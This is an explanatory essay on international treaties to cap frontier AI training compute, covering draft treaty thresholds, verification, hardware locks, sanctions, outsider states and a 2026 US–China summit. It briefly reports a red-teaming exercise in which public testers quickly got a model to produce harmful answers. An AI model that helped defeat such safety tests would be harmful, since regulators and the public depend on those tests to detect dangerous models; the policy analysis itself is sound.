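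In 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly only to set up a group of experts on solar geoengineering, and withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree. Several African governments instead wanted a non-use agreement, which Frank Biermann and other scholars had proposed in 2022. Members would promise not to fund or deploy the technology, permit outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. These promises cover only a member's own conduct, so a country that stayed out would lose nothing.

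In 2025 Florida banned geoengineering within the state, a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles, but none of these actions produced international rules.

Rules against cancelling the cooling are also patchy. Russia's 120 million tonnes of methane would count as about 3.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide under the usual 100-year comparison, more than all of Russia's emissions in 1990. Russia would miss its target under the Paris Agreement, but the agreement has no penalty for that. The law is stricter about HFC-152a and difluoromethane, which Russia is less likely to use. Countries must reduce production of both under the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

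The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. It restricts trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, and a fund helps poorer members pay for substitutes. Every country in the UN has joined. But substitutes for the old refrigerants turned out to be fairly cheap, and nobody expected better refrigerators to provide a military advantage. Climate diplomacy therefore offers compute negotiators some useful clauses, but no example of an agreement that stopped a state determined to undermine it.

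### What the compute proposals contain

Proposals for a compute treaty are more recent and much more specific. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews those published since 2023 and finds that most would regulate models above a training compute threshold. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the lowest limit in a 2023 draft that would ban training above 10²¹ FLOP and have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the number. A single H100 could reach that limit in a month. A draft by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The table adds the two thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty and shows the cost of reaching each threshold at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour.

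| Draft | Threshold in FLOP | Rule above the threshold | Cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Ban | $1,900 |
| MIRI | 10²² | Approval needed | $19,000 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Joint laboratory only | $190,000 |
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | Ban | $1.9 million |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | $48 million |

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" without a fixed cap. Developers above a threshold would submit to audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. States would give up less than under a fixed cap, so they might be more willing to sign. But the institutes would have to recognise a dangerous model when they tested it, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can't yet certify a model as safe. "Conditional" in their title refers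 to what the auditors find, whereas a conditional cap is one that a state keeps only as long as its rival does the same.

In MIRI's draft, the most complete, Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them, so a ban on new models alone would leave rivals a large loophole. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector on the site.

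Every cluster of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners would need to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since Scher and colleagues admit that some countries might first have to build more data centres to hold the chips.

The draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this clause but think the cap would fail without it, because better algorithms would make dangerous training possible on ever smaller clusters. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview them and keep track of where they work.

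This is probably the hardest clause to enforce. Developing a new algorithm requires no visible infrastructure such as a substation or cooling towers, and AI may do some of the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if existing models could do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people used those models as well as how they trained new ones. Amodei says that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, so the draft may already need controls on use.

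### Who enforces the agreement against the United States and China?

An executive council would run the agreement, and its first two members would be the United States and China. The council would need consensus to approve a surprise inspection, declare a violation or call for sanctions. Once it approved an inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But either country could block an inspection on its own territory. If American intelligence found a suspicious building in Sichuan, for example, China could refuse to approve the inspection.

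ENMOD has the same weakness, and it is hard to see how to avoid it, because neither country would sign an agreement that let the other outvote it. The agreement would still have some use despite the veto, because a refusal would itself look suspicious and both countries would keep their own intelligence services. The draft also lets any member act alone against a serious violation, and the council would review the action afterwards. But the council couldn't force either country to comply, so each would have to judge for itself whether staying in was worthwhile.

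### Would a conditional cap hold?

A conditional cap uses each state's own power to resume as the penalty. Take the small game from earlier with risks of 2% and 3%, in which each state would rather push on whatever the other does, and suppose the two states play it repeatedly. While both keep the cap, each gets 4 per round. If B cheats, it gets 8 for one round, then A resumes and both get 2 in every round after that. B does better by cheating only if it values the next round at less than

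(8 − 4) ÷ (8 − 2) = 2/3

of the present one.

A round here lasts as long as B stays ahead, which is the time A needs to notice the violation, respond and train a similar model. If that takes six months, B would cheat only if it valued next year at less than 44% of this year, and few governments are that impatient. If it takes four years, the threshold rises to about 90%, and many governments might fall below it.

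So A has to be able to catch up quickly, which means keeping its chips and engineers ready. But the same readiness would let A break out of the cap quickly, and B would know that. The Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during a moratorium, and either state could make similar preparations under a cap.

The calculation also assumes that a six-month lead gives B only six months of advantage. If a strong enough model let B gain a permanent military lead in that time, A's later response would not deter B. A may also be reluctant to resume training if it fears large models itself.

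States can also agree that a treaty will take effect only once certain countries have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries. This protects each of them from being bound while a rival is free, but it also gives each one a veto, and the treaty has still not taken effect. A treaty capping compute could require ratification by only the United States and China. Other countries could join later, as long as the two had some way of dealing with those that didn't.

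### Rewards, sanctions and sabotage

A state is less likely to leave an agreement that benefits it. In the small game, a joint cap that froze A's lead was worth only 1 unit to B, so B would push on alone at any risk below 9%. Each extra unit of benefit lowers that threshold by one percentage point. If A added a package worth 3 units to B, B would push on only at risks below 6%.

The package might include access to the best existing American models, or chips to run them on. MIRI's draft includes a similar incentive, since only members could buy AI chips or keep large clusters. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up nuclear weapons. But a state can also train models on many of the chips it receives for running them, so giving B chips to keep it in the agreement would shorten B's breakout time. Giving B access to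 models through a monitored online service would be safer, though B might not want to depend on a service that A could switch off.

Threatening to cut off chips is the other side of this offer, and it works best if the rival still has something to lose. The United States already denies China many advanced chips, so it may now get more from offering to relax the controls than from threatening to tighten them. Scher and colleagues are especially careful about the machines that make chips, because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a factory could supply a state with new chips long after that state had left the agreement. Under their draft, a country could buy such machines only if both the United States and China agreed.

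Economic sanctions have a mixed record against states determined to get a weapon. North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT in 1993, changed its mind, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm. China trades far more with the rest of the world, so it would have more to lose from sanctions, but so would the countries imposing them.

Beyond sanctions, MIRI's draft allows "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. A state would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

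*Superintelligence Strategy* would rely on such threats even without a treaty. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because each state would know that others could sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. Such a threat might well deter a smaller country, but it is much less convincing against China. Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it is hard to believe that Beijing would accept the bombing of a Chinese data centre as routine enforcement because of a clause it had once signed. Covert sabotage is more plausible, but states could also use it against permitted data centres and claim to be enforcing the treaty.

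### Should the chips enforce the limit?

Engineers might avoid some of these problems by building the rules into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a secure processor that would sit next to each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop the chip from doing forbidden work. They therefore distinguish agreements in which the hardware only verifies compliance from those in which it enforces the rules.

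A lock that blocks forbidden training, unlike a monitor that only reports it, also limits how states that obey the rules can respond when another state cheats. Suppose B secretly learns how to disable the locks on its chips. A discovers the forbidden training after one month and could train an equivalent model in another month. If A's chips only report what they do, A can start immediately and B is ahead for two months. If A's chips have working locks, A must first change the rules or replace the hardware. The change might need the approval of other members, including B. If the change takes six months, B is ahead for eight months instead of two.

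A longer lead makes cheating more attractive. In the repeated game, B would cheat with a two-month lead only if it valued next year less than 9% as much as this year. With an eight-month lead, that threshold rises to 54%. Both figures suggest that the agreement would hold, but it is clearly less stable with the locks. A state that suspected its rival of having broken the locks might also break its own.

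If B needed a year of conspicuous work to remove the locks, A would have a year's warning and could start unlocking its own chips at the same time. Locks would therefore make the agreement more stable if breaking them is slow and visible, and less stable if a state can do it quickly and in secret. A determined state could probably break the locks on present chips, so for now an agreement that relies only on verification looks better.

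Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a switch in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and that the device would shut down if the two disagreed. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the price of the chip. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand and a state had tampered with 1,000, the chance of finding at least one would be

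1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

Inspectors would almost certainly find at least one of 10,000 tampered devices, so a state would struggle to tamper with enough devices for a large forbidden training run without being caught. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief may need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model, and inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that device.

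### States outside the agreement

Even if the United States and China both kept the cap, an outsider might train the forbidden model after the couple of years that Scher and colleagues estimate. Outsiders have broken up a treaty between two great powers before. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union, and President Bush cited the danger from terrorists and "rogue" states as a reason.

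Members of a compute agreement could do more about outsiders than climate negotiators could do about methane. Dozens of countries produce natural gas, and a country with its own gas field can release methane without anyone's permission. AI chips depend on far fewer suppliers. TSMC dominates the production of processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies supply most of the specialized memory. A coalition that included these companies' home governments could refuse to supply almost any outsider. China is building its own supply chain, which is another reason it would have to be a member.

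Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it promises to follow the treaty's principles and accepts international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

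Cutting off chips would delay an outsider, but perhaps not by as much as one might hope. Suppose an outside state has 1% of the effective compute that a dangerous model requires. If its chips double and its algorithms improve threefold every year, it needs

ln 100 ÷ ln 6 = 2.6 years.

Even with no new chips, an outside state would still achieve the 100-fold gain through better algorithms. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, this would take 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3). If the members' limits on research also slowed this improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than 11 years. The unpopular research clause would therefore delay the outside state much longer than the chip embargo would, assuming that outsiders get most of their ideas from the members.

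A member also has to be able to leave if an outsider gets too close. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then have time to respond to an outsider that had obtained the chips and started building. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines.

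Finke's clause is easier to accept but less safe. After four months, the departing state would still have all its chips, and with 100,000 H100s it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP a month later. The stricter clause would prevent that if states obeyed it, but a state leaving to train a forbidden model would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first. Its refusal would at least warn the other states.

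### What happens when the cap ends?

A cap doesn't have to stop companies from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. If the number of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after three years effective compute has grown by

2³ × 3³ = 8 × 27 = 216.

If developers trained no new large models during that time, the first one after the cap could use 216 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. A model that would have taken 29 days to train at the start could take a little over three hours by the end. The jump would be smaller if developers kept training at the old maximum, because their models would already use the better algorithms.

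| What happened during a three-year cap | Jump when it ends |
|---|---|
| More chips and better algorithms, but no new large models | 216-fold |
| Better algorithms and no new large models, but no more chips | 27-fold |
| More chips and better algorithms, with training at the old maximum | 8-fold |
| More chips, but no progress in algorithms | 8-fold |

A sudden stop to solar geoengineering would cause a similar problem, a rapid warming that climate scientists call termination shock. In both cases, the world ends up roughly where it would have been without the intervention, but gets there much faster. Without a cap, developers would also have reached 216 times the effective compute after three years. But they would have trained several generations of models on the way, and could have found faults in the smaller ones before building the larger ones.

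Some researchers think climate writers exaggerate the danger of termination shock. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that most studies had covered how bad a sudden stop would be but not how likely it was. Aerosols stay up for months, so operators would have time to restart after an attack or an accident, and several countries could keep spare aircraft. A planned end could be gradual. Stopping the mild scheme after ten years would cause little shock, because it would be masking only about 0.2°C of warming.

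These arguments apply only partly to compute. A short cap, like a small dose of aerosols, leads to a small jump when it ends, about sixfold after one year. The members could also lift the cap gradually, since no physical process forces anyone to train a huge model the day it expires. If they let effective compute grow 36-fold a year instead of the usual sixfold, the backlog from a three-year cap would take three years to clear.

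But a gradual end requires everyone to cooperate when they have the most to gain from cheating. Operators can prevent termination shock by continuing something cheap that most of them want. To prevent a jump in compute, governments have to keep refusing something valuable while eight times as many chips are ready to use. Spare capacity therefore makes a compute cap more fragile, although it makes a climate programme safer. MIRI's draft would address this by letting the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, but chipmakers would certainly fight that clause.

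#### When should the members lift it?

Finke examined eight earlier treaties and treaty systems, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none specified an achievement that would end it. They mostly covered what happens if a member wants to leave early. Finke judges possible conditions for ending a compute agreement by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when the members have met them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

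No condition does well on all four. Everyone can recognise a fixed date, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the last year preparing for a race. The members could wait until AI had caused no serious incidents for some time, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause one. A panel of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to let it decide.

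Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes a company that paid testers to make its model produce harmful answers. In 3,000 hours, none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that lifted the cap once a model passed the first test would have lifted it too early.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

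A state that wanted to race could refuse both the conditions and the extension, since an extension would need agreement. Settling the conditions later carries this risk, even though it seems sensible to wait until people know enough to choose them. If the cap then ended after five years of growth in chips and algorithms, the jump could be 6⁵, or almost 7,800-fold. It would be safer for the cap to continue by default and rise in small steps unless the members agreed on something else. Scher and colleagues go further and give their agreement no end date. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had built up a record, over years, of solving the problems of controlling AI. A state that doubted this would ever happen might not sign.

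### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

The United States and China, which would have to lead such an agreement, are talking about AI but, as far as public accounts show, not about a compute cap. After the two countries' September summit, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

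The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

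The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control and called for coordination against safety risks, but it does not mention an agreement on military AI. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", which Xinhua does not mention, and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

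None of these accounts includes a limit on training, a register of chips or a right to inspect data centres. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions concerns how a state uses its models, so a state could honour it while training models of any size. The promise would also be very hard to check from outside.

Chips remain a source of conflict. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the new American export rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites the consultant George Chen's view that the two sides may prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Ng expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they take up compute, they are more likely to start by exchanging information about large data centres than by agreeing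 on a cap. MIRI's staged plan for reaching its full treaty also begins with transparency and confidence-building.
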